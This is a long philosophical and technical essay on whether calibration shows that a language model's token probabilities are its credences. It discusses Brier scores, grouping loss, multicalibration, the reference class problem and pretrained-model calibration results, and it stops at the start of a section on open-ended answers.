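# Does calibration show that a language model's token probabilities are its credences?

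## Token probabilities, credences and the argument from calibration

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of it. Suppose a model receives a question with two options and gives 0.7 to the letter A and 0.3 to the letter B. Suppose too that, when it gives a letter 0.7 on questions of this kind, that letter is the right answer 70% of the time. Is the model 70% confident that A is right?

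When a language model assigns 0.7 to an answer letter, that number is in the first place the probability that the letter comes next in a text. Many researchers write as if it were the model's credence, or degree of confidence, in the answer. Calibration, the agreement between probability and success rate, makes that reading tempting because a person who was right seven times in ten when "70% sure" would count as knowing how sure to be. Getting from the letter's probability to a credence in the answer takes several steps, and people who accept some of them reject others.

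### Where the 0.7 comes from

The pieces of text are tokens: words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe how a network gets from input tokens to a probability. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of processing blocks then revises these vectors so that each comes to reflect the tokens around it. From the output of the last block the network computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

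$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{x_i/T}}$$

Here $x_k$ is the logit of token $k$, $N$ is the size of the vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, a number that the user chooses. One run from input text to probabilities is called a forward pass. To write text, the program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the network again. In the example, it would write "A" about seven times out of ten.

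Changing the temperature changes the token probabilities but not the logits that the network computes. If A gets 0.7 and B gets 0.3 at $T = 1$, and the other tokens get almost nothing, then the logit of A exceeds the logit of B by about 0.85. With the same logits, A gets 0.84 at $T = 0.5$ and 0.60 at $T = 2$.

Training determines a model's logits. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token across a very large body of text. A loss function penalises it more the less probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and an algorithm adjusts the network to lower the penalty. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call the result a base model, which is good at continuing text plausibly but unreliable at following instructions. To turn it into a chatbot, developers usually train it further on sample conversations and then on rewards. In reinforcement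 learning from human feedback, the best-known kind of reward-based training, people rate the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers adjust the first model towards outputs that score well. After pretraining, a probability of 0.7 on "A" is an estimate of how often such a text continues with "A". After reward-based training, it also reflects which answers earned a high score, and a high score need not go with accurate frequencies.

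### What a credence is

A credence is a degree of confidence, between 0 and 1, in a proposition. A proposition is what a complete sentence claims, for instance that Paris is in France. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, point out that a credence of 0.99 in this proposition is a very strong belief that Paris is in France, not a belief that Paris has a 99% chance of being in France. The higher the credence, the harder it is supposed to be for new evidence to dislodge the belief.

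Mentalists take a credence to be a real state of mind that, together with what the person wants, causes behaviour. For example, a walker takes an umbrella because she has a credence of 0.7 in rain and dislikes getting wet. Behaviourists, whose view is common in microeconomics, start from the person's choices. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that if someone's preferences meet certain conditions, one can represent her as maximising expected utility with a particular set of credences. One of these conditions is transitivity, which requires that if she prefers x to y and y to z, she also prefers x to z. On the behaviourist view, her credences are derived from her choices, and nothing follows about what goes on in her head.

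Keeling and Street argue that people who attribute credences to language models must mean the mentalist kind. A behaviourist would need to show that a model chooses consistently, but researchers mostly cite other evidence, such as the confidence a model reports or how often it repeats an answer. Researchers also expect credences to help explain the model's processing, which a construct without causes or effects could not do. Here, "credence" therefore means a mental state, not necessarily made of neurons, that helps explain behaviour. On the simplest version of this view, a model has credences if some computational state plays the role in it that confidence plays in a person. Keeling and Street note that one can hold this view about credences without holding it about conscious experience.

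### The argument

A model is calibrated if, of the answers to which it gives probability p, a fraction p are correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, who use this definition, separate token probabilities from the confidence that a model states in words and from behaviour such as hedging or refusing to answer. A model can be well calibrated on one of these and badly calibrated on another. The argument at issue starts from token probabilities. Laid out in full, it has four premises:

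1. Token probabilities carry over to propositions: the 0.7 on the letter A is also a probability for the claim that option A is right.
2. Read in this way, the probabilities are calibrated across questions.
3. Calibration across questions is informative about each single distribution, including the one for the question at hand.
4. The best explanation of a calibrated distribution is that the model has a graded confidence in the answer.

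So the model is 70% confident in A.

Treating token probabilities as probabilities of propositions depends heavily on the multiple-choice format. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, labelled each possible answer with a letter and read off the probability of each letter. They considered it crucial that the options appear in the text before the model answers. Otherwise, "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" split the probability of one answer. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, stated the general worry by distinguishing uncertainty about how to express a claim from uncertainty about the claim itself. For example, when someone thinks a vaccine will probably work, their confidence is about the vaccine rather than the word "vaccine".

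Lettered options remove the problem of paraphrase, but they leave another in place. A text that records a weak pupil's exam may well go on with the wrong letter, and a good predictor of that text should give the wrong letter a high probability. Hofweber and colleagues state the objection flatly: these probabilities concern how likely a token is to appear in a text, and not the strength of a belief. (They go on to propose a rule that gets credences out of the probabilities of "yes" and "no" all the same.)

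The claim that the probabilities are calibrated is empirical, and for pretrained models on multiple-choice questions it is the least disputed part of the argument. Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration in their largest models. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) treat the distribution over the letters A to D as a prediction, and they consider the evidence that pretrained models are calibrated strong.

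Calibration, however, is a property of a whole set of answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a model that is perfectly calibrated because it assigns 0.7 to every answer and is right 70% of the time. Anyone who uses calibration to draw a conclusion about the model's state on one question has to explain why the success rate over many questions bears on that state.

The appeal to the best explanation is weaker the more plausible the rival explanations are. Lin and colleagues mention one rival, that a model could be calibrated "by simply imitating a calibrated individual", without sharing that individual's beliefs. They thought this unlikely for the model they had trained to state its confidence in words, partly because its strengths and weaknesses in arithmetic differ so much from a human's that copying human expressions of doubt would not have produced the right numbers.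 Another possible explanation is that one set of components in the network would, acting alone, put nearly all the probability on A, and another set nearly all of it on B, and that adding their contributions gives 0.7 and 0.3. It would then be an open question whether anything in the network amounts to a confidence of 0.7 in A.

Keeling and Street examine a similar inference that starts from models' abilities instead of their calibration. If a model navigates a simulated space using text commands and then describes the space correctly, it might be able to do so because it has degrees of confidence about the layout. They think this inference is too quick, since statistical patterns in language could explain the same ability. They do see some evidence for credences in work on probes, which are small separate networks trained to tell true statements from false ones using only a model's internal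 activity. Probes do better than chance, so the activity carries information about truth. But a probe would also succeed if the model had desires that happened to correlate with the truth, and even a belief-like representation need not have a numerical strength. Keeling and Street conclude that model credences are plausible but that the evidence for them is inconclusive.

Hofweber and colleagues raise a difficulty for the argument. They hold that truth is the standard of correctness for belief, so a false belief is defective simply because it is false. The standard for a pretrained model's internal states is whether they help to predict the text, so a state that misrepresents the world is not defective if the text is wrong in the same way. They conclude that pretrained models do not in general have beliefs, while models trained with rewards for truthfulness might. Reward-based training tends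 to damage calibration, so if they are right, calibration is best in the models with the weakest claim to having beliefs.

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a system trained to predict tokens does nothing except predict tokens. Pointing out this fallacy doesn't quite answer the objection from Hofweber and colleagues, because they grant that a pretrained model may represent the world and deny only that its representations have the function of being true. The weak point in their position is probably the account of how a state acquires that function, and they concede that it is unclear exactly what this requires.

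### Three strengths of conclusion

Someone who accepts the argument could draw one of three conclusions. The strongest is that the token probability is the credence. A more cautious one is that the token probability is evidence of a credence, which might have a somewhat different value. The weakest is that it is useful to treat the token probability as a credence, whether or not the model has any.

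Temperature is a problem for the bold version. If the token probability is the credence, a user who raises $T$ from 1 to 2 lowers the model's confidence in A from 0.70 to 0.60 without changing the network. Keeling and Street reply that a credence, if there is one, must belong to the model and not to the user's settings, and they suggest reading the probabilities at the temperature used in training, typically 1. That choice is not arbitrary, but it selects the model's estimates of which token comes next, so it settles which number to use without showing that the number measures belief.

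On the evidential version, a probability of 0.7 on the letter A is something like an instrument reading. *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026) states this attitude carefully. It says that token probabilities measure what language is likely after a prompt, and that one may recover beliefs about states of the world from them if one has defined, calibrated and tested the channel. The target in that work is a reference probability for each state given the evidence, so one can test the channel against it. We have no such reference for a model's own credence. Calibration compares the token probability with the answer key, which contains the right answers, not the model's degree of confidence in them. Getting from calibration to the model's confidence again requires the inference to the best explanation.

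The claim that the probabilities are useful needs only the first two premises. Suppose a program passes a question on to a doctor whenever the model's top answer has a probability below 0.8. If the probabilities are calibrated on the questions that come in, at least 80% of the answers the program keeps will be right, whether or not the model has a mind.

### What researchers mean by a model's confidence

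Researchers differ in how literally they attribute knowledge or confidence to models. Kadavath and colleagues wrote that a model "must know something about what it knows" if it stays calibrated when asked whether it has the answer to a question. Nakkiran and colleagues say that pretrained models can "meaningfully assess confidence" in their answers, though they tend to put the word "know" in quotation marks. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, are more literal. They gave models factual questions with four options and rescaled the logits with the temperature that minimized calibration error on 1,000 separate questions. They then called the probability of the chosen answer the model's confidence and, in one place, its "subjective certainty". Calibration produced by such a fit is hardly evidence that the probability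 was already a credence, and their case rests instead on whether it predicts when a model declines to answer.

Keeling and Street identified three main techniques for estimating a language model's confidence. Researchers may ask a model how confident it is that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* and take the figure it gives. They may ask many times who directed the film, and infer a confidence of about 95% if the model answers "David Fincher" in 95 of 100 trials. Or they may ask whether the claim is "True" or "False" and use the probability the model assigns to "True". Researchers describe these measures in different ways. Lampinen and colleagues, whom Keeling and Street quote, wrote in 2022 that the probability of the top answers "can be interpreted as a kind of confidence measure". In 2024, Ye and colleagues compared models of equal accuracy to students who tick the same exam answer with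 different degrees of certainty.

Keeling and Street think that researchers who describe a model as confident generally mean it literally. The sentences look like descriptions of a model's credences, and researchers support them with measurements, which makes little sense unless there is a fact to measure. Keeling and Street then consider two non-literal readings. The first treats "the model is 70% confident" as shorthand for a statement about which token follows which. They reject it because researchers attribute confidence about films and history, not just about tokens. That reason seems insufficient, since "70% confident that Fincher directed it" could be shorthand for "gives 0.7 to the token that expresses this answer", which is still a statement about tokens.

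The other candidate Keeling and Street consider is that researchers merely want calibrated numbers for practical purposes and do not care whether the numbers reflect anything in the model. Their reply to this one is better. Much of this research aims at honest systems, and Kadavath and colleagues say outright that honesty requires a system to evaluate its own level of confidence faithfully. Lin and colleagues also worry about a model that imitates a calibrated person, and that worry presupposes a difference between the confidence a model shows and the confidence it has. But the reply covers only research that aims at honesty. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want trustworthy evaluation, and the measures they recommend need only a confidence score and a judgement of whether the answer was correct. Keeling and Street allow for such exceptions.

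Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that words such as "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see language models as more human-like than they are. Keeling, Grzankowski and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, call sceptics about such attributions deflationists, and those who accept at least some of them inflationists. Keeling and Street's point about literal meaning does not settle that dispute, and they don't claim that it does. If researchers mean what they write and models have no credences, all their credence attributions are false. Even if models do have credences, the attributions could still be generally false, because the techniques behind them might not track those credences.

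## What calibration says about many answers and leaves open about one

The third premise of the argument from calibration is that calibration across many questions is informative about the distribution on each of them. To put calibration in symbols, let $S$ be the probability that a model gives to its chosen answer, and let $Y$ be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model is calibrated if

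$$P(Y=1 \mid S=p)=p$$

for every value $p$ that it gives. The left-hand side is the success rate among all questions with the same $p$. A single question contributes one right or wrong answer to that rate.

*Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) calls this top-label calibration because it concerns only the option with the highest probability. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to A and 0.1 each to B, C and D on a set of questions. If A is right 70% of the time, the model is top-label calibrated on them, even if B is right the other 30% of the time and C and D are never right. Joint calibration is stricter and requires the success rate of each option to match its probability. Someone who wants to read the 0.1 on C as a credence too needs joint calibration.

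In practice a model rarely gives exactly the same probability twice, so researchers sort answers into bins, for instance one bin for all probabilities between 0.7 and 0.8. The binned calibration error, usually called expected calibration error, is

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

where $N$ is the number of answers, $n_b$ the number in bin $b$, $\text{acc}_b$ the share of them that are right, and $\text{conf}_b$ their average probability. Binning can hide errors. Suppose half the answers in the bin have probability 0.72 and are right 78% of the time, and the other half have probability 0.78 and are right 72% of the time. Both averages are 0.75, so the bin adds nothing to the measured error although every probability in it is off by 0.06. Perez-Lebel and colleagues note that binning makes the calibration error look smaller than it is.

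### Three calibrated forecasters

The Brier score, which meteorologists adopted after Brier proposed it in 1950, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower scores are better. If an event has chance $q$ and a forecaster states probability $p$, her expected score is $(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$, which is smallest when $p=q$. A score with this property is called proper, and under it a forecaster has no reason to state anything except her actual probability.

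If one groups the answers by stated probability, the score splits into three parts:

$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k-\bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability stated for group $k$, $a_k$ is the share of right answers in that group, and $\bar a$ is the share overall. Reliability is zero for a calibrated forecaster. Resolution measures sharpness and is large when the groups have very different success rates. Uncertainty depends only on the answers, so it is the same for everyone who rates them.

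Suppose a pupil answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. Ada, Ben and Cara each state, for every answer, the probability that it is right. The uncertainty term is $0.7\times0.3=0.21$ for all three.

| | Stated probabilities | Right answers | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.7 on all 1,000 | 700 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Ben | 0.9 on 500, 0.5 on 500 | 450 and 250 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
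| Cara | 1 on 700, 0 on 300 | 700 and 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |

All three are perfectly calibrated. Ada needs to know only the pupil's overall success rate, so she could rate the answers without reading them. Cara can tell every right answer from every wrong one. Under the earlier rule, answers rated below 0.8 go to a doctor, which means all 1,000 with Ada's ratings, 500 with Ben's and 300 with Cara's.

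Foster and Hart argued in *Calibeating* (2023) that a test of expertise should use the Brier score, because a forecaster can always make the calibration error arbitrarily small. In their example, it rains every other day. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain on each rainy day and 0% on each dry day, while another gives 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25, respectively.

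Foster and Hart call the part of the score that remains once calibration is perfect "refinement"; it equals uncertainty minus resolution. Their follow-up, *Proper Calibeating* (2026), shows that calibration under the Brier score carries over to every bounded proper score, but comparisons of refinement do not. Of two perfectly calibrated forecasters, one can do at least as well as the other on the Brier score but worse on another proper score, so which one is more informative can depend on the score used.

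### Errors that cancel

Suppose Ben's two groups are 500 geography answers, 90% of them right, and 500 medical answers, 50% of them right. Ada's 0.7 is then 0.2 too low for every geography answer and 0.2 too high for every medical one, and the errors cancel in her record. Perez-Lebel and colleagues give the example of a calibrated classifier that assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to everyone in a group, 60% of whom have cancer. It could be that everyone in one half of the group has cancer and only 20% of the other half do. They also construct a calibrated classifier that makes the best possible yes-or-no decisions but gives a wrong probability in every case.

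They call what calibration misses the grouping loss. They compare each forecast with the true probability of the outcome given everything in the input, and split the expected score into a calibration loss, a grouping loss and an irreducible loss. For the Brier score, the grouping loss is the variance of the true probabilities among cases with the same forecast. If every geography answer has a 0.9 chance of being right and every medical answer a 0.5 chance, Ada's score of 0.21 is the sum of a calibration loss of 0, a grouping loss of 0.04 and an irreducible loss of 0.17.

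We can't measure the whole grouping loss because we don't have the true probabilities. But we can establish a minimum if we take all the cases with a forecast of, say, 0.7, divide them into regions by their features, and compare the success rates. If the rate is 0.6 in one half of the cases and 0.8 in the other, the grouping loss among those cases is at least 0.01. This comparison misses differences within each region, which a finer division might reveal. Putting unequal forecasts into one bin also inflates the estimate, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues correct for that. When they applied their estimator to pretrained vision and language networks, they found grouping loss, notably where the test data differed from the training data.

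A forecast with grouping loss may still be a credence. The answer to a factual question is already settled, so given the full text of the question and a fixed answer key, the "true probability" that option A is right is 0 or 1. By that standard, only Cara's figures are ever correct, and any sensible person's 0.7 is wrong. Dawid wrote in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that one should rarely treat a personal probability as an estimate of some underlying objective probability. It is better to treat it as an estimate of the outcome itself, made with the information at hand. Ada's 0.7 could be a reasonable credence for someone who knows nothing about the answers except the pupil's success rate. Her calibration does not show how much she knows about the answer in front of her, or whether she has considered that answer at all.

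One remedy is to require calibration within subgroups. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) made this requirement precise by introducing multicalibration, which was meant to protect against discrimination in automated predictions. Multicalibration requires a predictor to be calibrated on every subgroup in a specified collection, and the subgroups may overlap. If the collection contains "geography" and "medicine", Ben meets the requirement but Ada doesn't. The collection can be very rich, as long as an efficient procedure can pick out each subgroup, and the predictor loses essentially no accuracy by meeting the requirement.

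Ben passes only until someone divides the questions into smaller subgroups. Perhaps the pupil got 99% of the questions about European capitals right and 81% of the questions about rivers. If the two sets are equally large, Ben's 0.9 on geography is 0.09 too low for capitals and 0.09 too high for rivers, and the errors cancel. One can then split rivers into large and small, and keep splitting until each subgroup holds a single question. A single question has a success rate of 0 or 1, so at that point only Cara passes.

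Computation sets a limit well before that. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) reports that achieving multicalibration for a collection of subgroups requires a learning procedure that can detect weak patterns across that collection, and that such a procedure is sufficient. It also describes full multicalibration as infeasible in practice when there are more than a few possible outcomes. A test on lettered options with a modest list of subjects is feasible, and passing it would rule out many cancelling errors, but the guarantee would cover only the subgroups on the list.

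### The choice of a reference class

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A single case belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and it is unclear which frequency gives the probability of the case. Van Fraassen (1983), in *Calibration*, gives an example from Toronto. Someone reads in an almanac that about one day in five brings precipitation, and gives the probability of precipitation as 1/5. Asked next about snow, he looks out at a cold, overcast December sky and says 1/3. Each figure may be right for its class, but together they make snow more probable than precipitation of any kind.

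Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem also affects interpretations of probability other than frequentism. Versions of the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist interpretations each face a variant of it. He thinks the versions that avoid it leave unclear why probability should guide inference or action. Hájek divides the problem into a metaphysical question and an epistemological one. The metaphysical question is what *the* probability of a case is. He dissolves it by taking conditional probability as basic, so that a case has one probability given that it belongs to one class and another given that it belongs to a different class, and needs no unconditional probability. The epistemological question is which of these probabilities to rely on, and he concedes that it remains.

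Calibration supplies one conditional probability, the probability that an answer is right *given that the model gave it 0.7*. If that is all an observer knows about the answer, 0.7 is a sensible credence for the observer to have. An observer who also knows that the question is about medicine should perhaps have a credence of 0.5. Both credences belong to the observer, who uses the model's output as evidence, as one would use a barometer reading. A barometer has no confidence in anything, so using the model's output this way doesn't show that the model has 0.7 confidence in its answer.

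One could try to remove the choice by requiring that the success rate stay the same however the class is divided. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) objects that nobody can meet or even verify this requirement with finite data and computation, because it covers every possible division. The paper instead proposes statistical methods such as multicalibration, which can reduce the problem for a great many predictions taken together but cannot solve it for any one of them.

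### Calibration and personal probability

In the 1980s, statisticians and philosophers argued about how calibration bears on personal probability, mostly using weather forecasters as their example. Van Fraassen gave calibration the largest role. He wanted to explain why a person's degrees of confidence should obey the laws of probability without treating them, as subjectivists usually did, as betting odds. He proposed that a judgment such as "rain is 60% likely" expresses an attitude, which events can vindicate or fail to vindicate. He took probabilistic judgments to be vindicated by being calibrated, so calibration plays the role for them that truth plays for ordinary theories. On his view, a judgment is unreasonable if vindication is ruled out from the start.

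He then proved that a set of judgments can, in principle, come arbitrarily close to perfect calibration on suitably extended sets of similar cases if and only if it obeys the probability axioms. He also proved a lemma about a forecaster who sorts days into non-overlapping reference classes and announces the frequency of rain in each day's class. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated if those frequencies are correct for the days being forecast.

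The lemma lets us infer calibration from good judgments, but van Fraassen's own examples show why we can't infer good judgments from calibration. In one, a forecaster assigns a probability of 0.3 to rain, 0.5 to rain or snow, and 0.3 to rain, snow or hail on each of 100 days. Rain never falls, rain or snow falls on 50 days, and at least one of the three falls on 60 days. Of the 200 statements given a probability of 0.3, 60 are true, so the pooled record is perfectly calibrated. Yet the forecaster's probabilities are incoherent, because "rain, snow or hail" can't be less probable than "rain or snow".

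A simpler example also bears on the third premise. Someone says that the probability of rain today is 1/6, then gives the same probability in answer to 1,000 questions about throws of a fair die. The record over all 1,001 forecasts will probably be good, but it is no evidence about whether 1/6 was a reasonable probability to give for rain. Van Fraassen responded by restricting the test to relevantly similar cases. He would have liked to define these as "cases for which the person selects the same reference class", but that selection is a hidden variable of the judgment, so he had to define similarity by the stated probabilities themselves. His theory also assumes that the speaker is expressing a judgment, and gives a standard for the success of such judgments. The argument from calibration was supposed to establish that a token probability expresses a judgment.

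Dawid approached the matter from the forecaster's own point of view. His forecaster is coherent, meaning that her probabilities obey the laws of probability, and she learns each day's outcome before forecasting the next. Someone picks out a set of test days by any rule whatever, provided that the rule decides whether to include a day before its outcome is known. Let $p_k$ be the proportion of rainy days among the test days up to day $k$, and $\pi_k$ the forecaster's average probability of rain on them. Dawid proved that, if the test days never run out, the forecaster must be certain that

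$$p_k-\pi_k\to 0.$$

This is because she expects the difference between outcome and forecast to average zero each day, whatever has happened so far. A rule that uses only past information cannot pick out days on which she expects to be wrong in a particular direction, so she expects her errors on the chosen days to average out. If the rule picks the days on which she says about 0.7, she is therefore certain she will be calibrated at 0.7.

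Dawid found this result troubling. If it rained on only 20% of the days for which a coherent forecaster said 30%, lowering her figures would make her incoherent, even though it seems sensible, because she already used all past outcomes in arriving at 30%. She has to treat any amount of evidence that she is miscalibrated as bad luck. In a comment printed with Dawid's article, Joseph Kadane replied that coherence was never meant to guarantee that beliefs match the world. Someone who is sure of rain on all odd-numbered days and of none on even-numbered days is also coherent, but will soon be wrong.

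The theorem starts from someone who has credences and derives what she expects of her record. It does not show that a forecaster with a good record has credences, or that any one of its forecasts is a belief. Dawid contrasted the individual forecaster with a constructed statistical system, such as one for medical diagnosis. He said the dilemma would be harmless for such a system, because people use it while it seems to work and modify or discard it when its predictions conflict with the facts. People can use a calibrated language model in the same way.

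The theorem suggests a much harder test than the usual one, because it covers every selection of days made in advance. A forecaster who says 50% every day while rain alternates with sunshine passes the ordinary calibration test, but fails if someone selects only the days that follow a dry day, since it rains on all of them. The more selections a forecaster passes, the more tightly each forecast is constrained. *Calibration-based empirical probability* (1985) proves that any two sequences of forecasts that both meet a natural criterion of empirical validity must eventually agree. This is the closest the older literature comes to drawing a conclusion about a single forecast from calibration over many. However, the result determines only the number, not whether it is the forecaster's credence, and nobody can check every selection with finite data.

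Others doubted that calibration bears on single forecasts. *The calibration question* (1984) dismisses the long-run frequency criterion as irrelevant to the probability of any particular event, and treats calibration as a property of a person's whole body of opinion. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld, in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985), objected to judging forecasts by their calibration. In the long run, every coherent forecaster who gets feedback is practically certain of being calibrated, so the prospect of calibration gives no reason to prefer one coherent opinion to another. In the short run, a calibration score is improper because it rewards forecasters for hiding what they know.

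In the short run, a forecaster can improve her expected calibration by misstating her credence. Suppose she has said 0.7 nine times and was right six times, and she is now 95% sure of the tenth answer. If she says 0.7 and is right, her record at 0.7 will be seven out of ten, which is perfect calibration. If she says 0.95, she leaves that record at six out of nine and starts a new group with one forecast, which cannot have a success rate of 0.95. Her expected calibration error, measured as the average squared gap between forecast and success rate, is about 0.0005 if she says 0.7 and about 0.006 if she says 0.95. The Brier score instead favors the honest forecast, with an expected penalty on the tenth answer of 0.05 if she says 0.95 and 0.11 if she says 0.7. So if a forecaster aims for a good calibration record, we may be unable to infer her credence from a stated 0.7, even if she has one.

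Dawid had left open whether some coherent forecaster could be calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985) showed in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none could. For any forecaster who uses a fixed rule to derive her forecasts from past outcomes, the true chance of rain could always differ from her forecast. It could be 0.3 whenever she forecasts 0.7, for example. She would then be miscalibrated at every value she uses repeatedly.

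Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, showed that a forecaster who draws some forecasts at random can make stated probabilities and observed frequencies arbitrarily close, whatever the sequence of outcomes. Suppose she may forecast only 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, and keeps a record of how often rain followed each value. If she has never used some value, or rain has followed it with the matching frequency, she forecasts that value. Otherwise rain must have come too often after a forecast of 0 and too seldom after a forecast of 1, so there are two neighbouring values, perhaps 0.6 and 0.7, where it came too often after the lower and too seldom after the higher. She picks one of the two at random, favouring the one with the smaller accumulated error. Rain increases the error if she picked 0.6 and reduces it if she picked 0.7, and a dry day does the opposite. With the right odds these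 effects nearly cancel on average whatever the weather, and she ends up calibrated to within roughly the gap between neighbouring values.

She knows no meteorology and has not looked out of the window. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* points out that such methods work even when an opponent chooses the events. Ada needed the pupil's success rate, so one could take her 0.7 as a credence based on it. Here the forecast depends on the forecaster's own past errors and a random draw, and it would be odd to say that her confidence in rain was 0.7 because the draw gave 0.7 rather than 0.6. So calibration alone cannot establish that a forecast is a belief about the event.

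The result doesn't show that language models are like this forecaster. Her method depends on learning each outcome before making the next forecast, but a model tested with fixed weights normally gets no feedback between questions. Its good calibration on the test must come from something else, which may well involve information about the questions.

### How much sharpness adds

The best defence of the third premise begins with this last point. Calibration is easy to achieve on its own but hard to combine with high resolution. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart identify expertise with how well a forecaster sorts cases into groups that get the same forecast. Ben put 500 of the 1,000 answers into his 0.9 group, and 450 of these were right. If he had picked 500 at random, he would have expected 350 right answers, with a standard deviation of about 7. His result is nearly 14 standard deviations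 better than chance, so his figures must depend on some feature of the individual answers that correlates with being right.

Sharpness also limits how far errors can cancel. If a calibrated model gives 0.99 to a group of answers, no half of that group can have a success rate below 0.98. The variance of the true probabilities within a group given forecast $p$ cannot exceed $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. We can therefore learn a good deal about most single cases from calibration when forecasts are extreme.

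At 0.7 the same limit is 0.21. Half of a calibrated group could have a success rate of 1 and the other half 0.4, or the model could have a success rate of 1 on 70% of the questions and 0 on the rest. The premise is therefore weakest for intermediate probabilities, where the question of graded confidence is most interesting. A high overall resolution doesn't help much, because it may come almost entirely from answers to which the model gives extreme probabilities.

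Good sorting and good calibration can also come from different sources. A forecaster who says 10% before every rainy day and 90% before every dry one sorts the days perfectly but is badly calibrated. Foster and Hart show that an outsider who knows nothing about the weather can repair such forecasts by replacing each 10%, for example, with how often it has rained after a 10% forecast so far. The outsider's forecasts eventually become as good as the original sorting allows. Kumaran and colleagues made a simpler repair of this kind when they fitted a temperature before calling a probability the model's confidence. In both cases, the information about the events is in the original forecasts, but the match between numbers and frequencies comes partly from someone who looked at the results.

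A defender can reply that a pretrained model needs no such repair if its raw probabilities are already calibrated and sharp. This makes a weaker version of the premise plausible, that such a model's probabilities carry more information about the individual questions than a constant success rate would. But the information may be coarse. Ben would get his figures by noticing only whether an answer was about geography or medicine, so he would give every geography answer the same 0.9. People form credences from such general facts too, so coarseness alone does not disqualify his 0.9. It does mean that a calibrated and fairly sharp record is compatible with very different processes behind a single probability, such as a judgment about the particular answer, a rule about its subject, or a combination of mechanisms that each favour a different answer.

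## Calibration in pretrained models and why next-token training produces it

Much of the early evidence for the second premise, that a model's probabilities are calibrated across questions, comes from four pretrained models that Kadavath and colleagues tested in 2022. The models ranged from 800 million to 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The questions came from BIG Bench, a large public collection of tests, and four other sets. These included MMLU, which has exam questions in many subjects, and TruthfulQA, which has questions people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions.

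The researchers plotted the probability a model assigned to each lettered option against how often options given that probability were right. For the largest models the two were nearly equal, even on logic puzzles that the models found difficult. Larger models were better calibrated, and including a few solved examples in the prompt improved calibration. Accuracy and calibration were not noticeably correlated across the BIG Bench tasks, so a model could be bad at a task and still be well calibrated on it.

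Calibration depended on the question format. It was worse when the model had to write out the chosen option in full, the usual BIG Bench format, than when it answered with a letter. It also got much worse when Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above". The 52-billion-parameter model gave this option too little probability, and even 20 solved examples did not help. The researchers point out that with concrete options a model only has to compare them, whereas "none of the above" requires it to judge whether each option is right.

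This failure matters when we treat the probability of an answer letter as a credence in the answer itself. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to option D, and D is then replaced with "none of the above". If exactly one of the original options was right, "none of the above" is right exactly when D was, so a model with a credence of 0.7 in D should also give 0.7 to "none of the above". Because of a general bias against "none of the above", models often give it a lower probability.

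The true/false format comes closer to asking about a proposition. The prompt contains a question and a proposed answer, and the model chooses between "True" and "False". Kadavath and colleagues tested each correct answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer. Their largest model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. It did less well when it had written the proposed answer itself. Without examples in the prompt, the probability of "True" was badly calibrated and typically close to 50%. Examples mainly improved calibration and did less to help separate right answers from wrong ones. Perhaps they mostly conveyed how often such answers are right, which is the kind of information Ada had about the pupil.

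They also trained the models to predict from a question alone whether they would answer it correctly. The large models' predictions were very well calibrated on trivia, the subject of the training questions. Calibration was often poor on other tasks, and the predictions were uniformly low on one that asks for a missing word. Still, the predictions responded to relevant information. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the largest model's predicted chance of answering correctly was 18%. Adding an encyclopedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised it to 78%.

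### Open answers grouped by meaning

Most answers, unlike a single letter, don't fit into one token. Nakkiran and colleagues looked for calibration in answers that a model phrases freely. They published the study in November 2025 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

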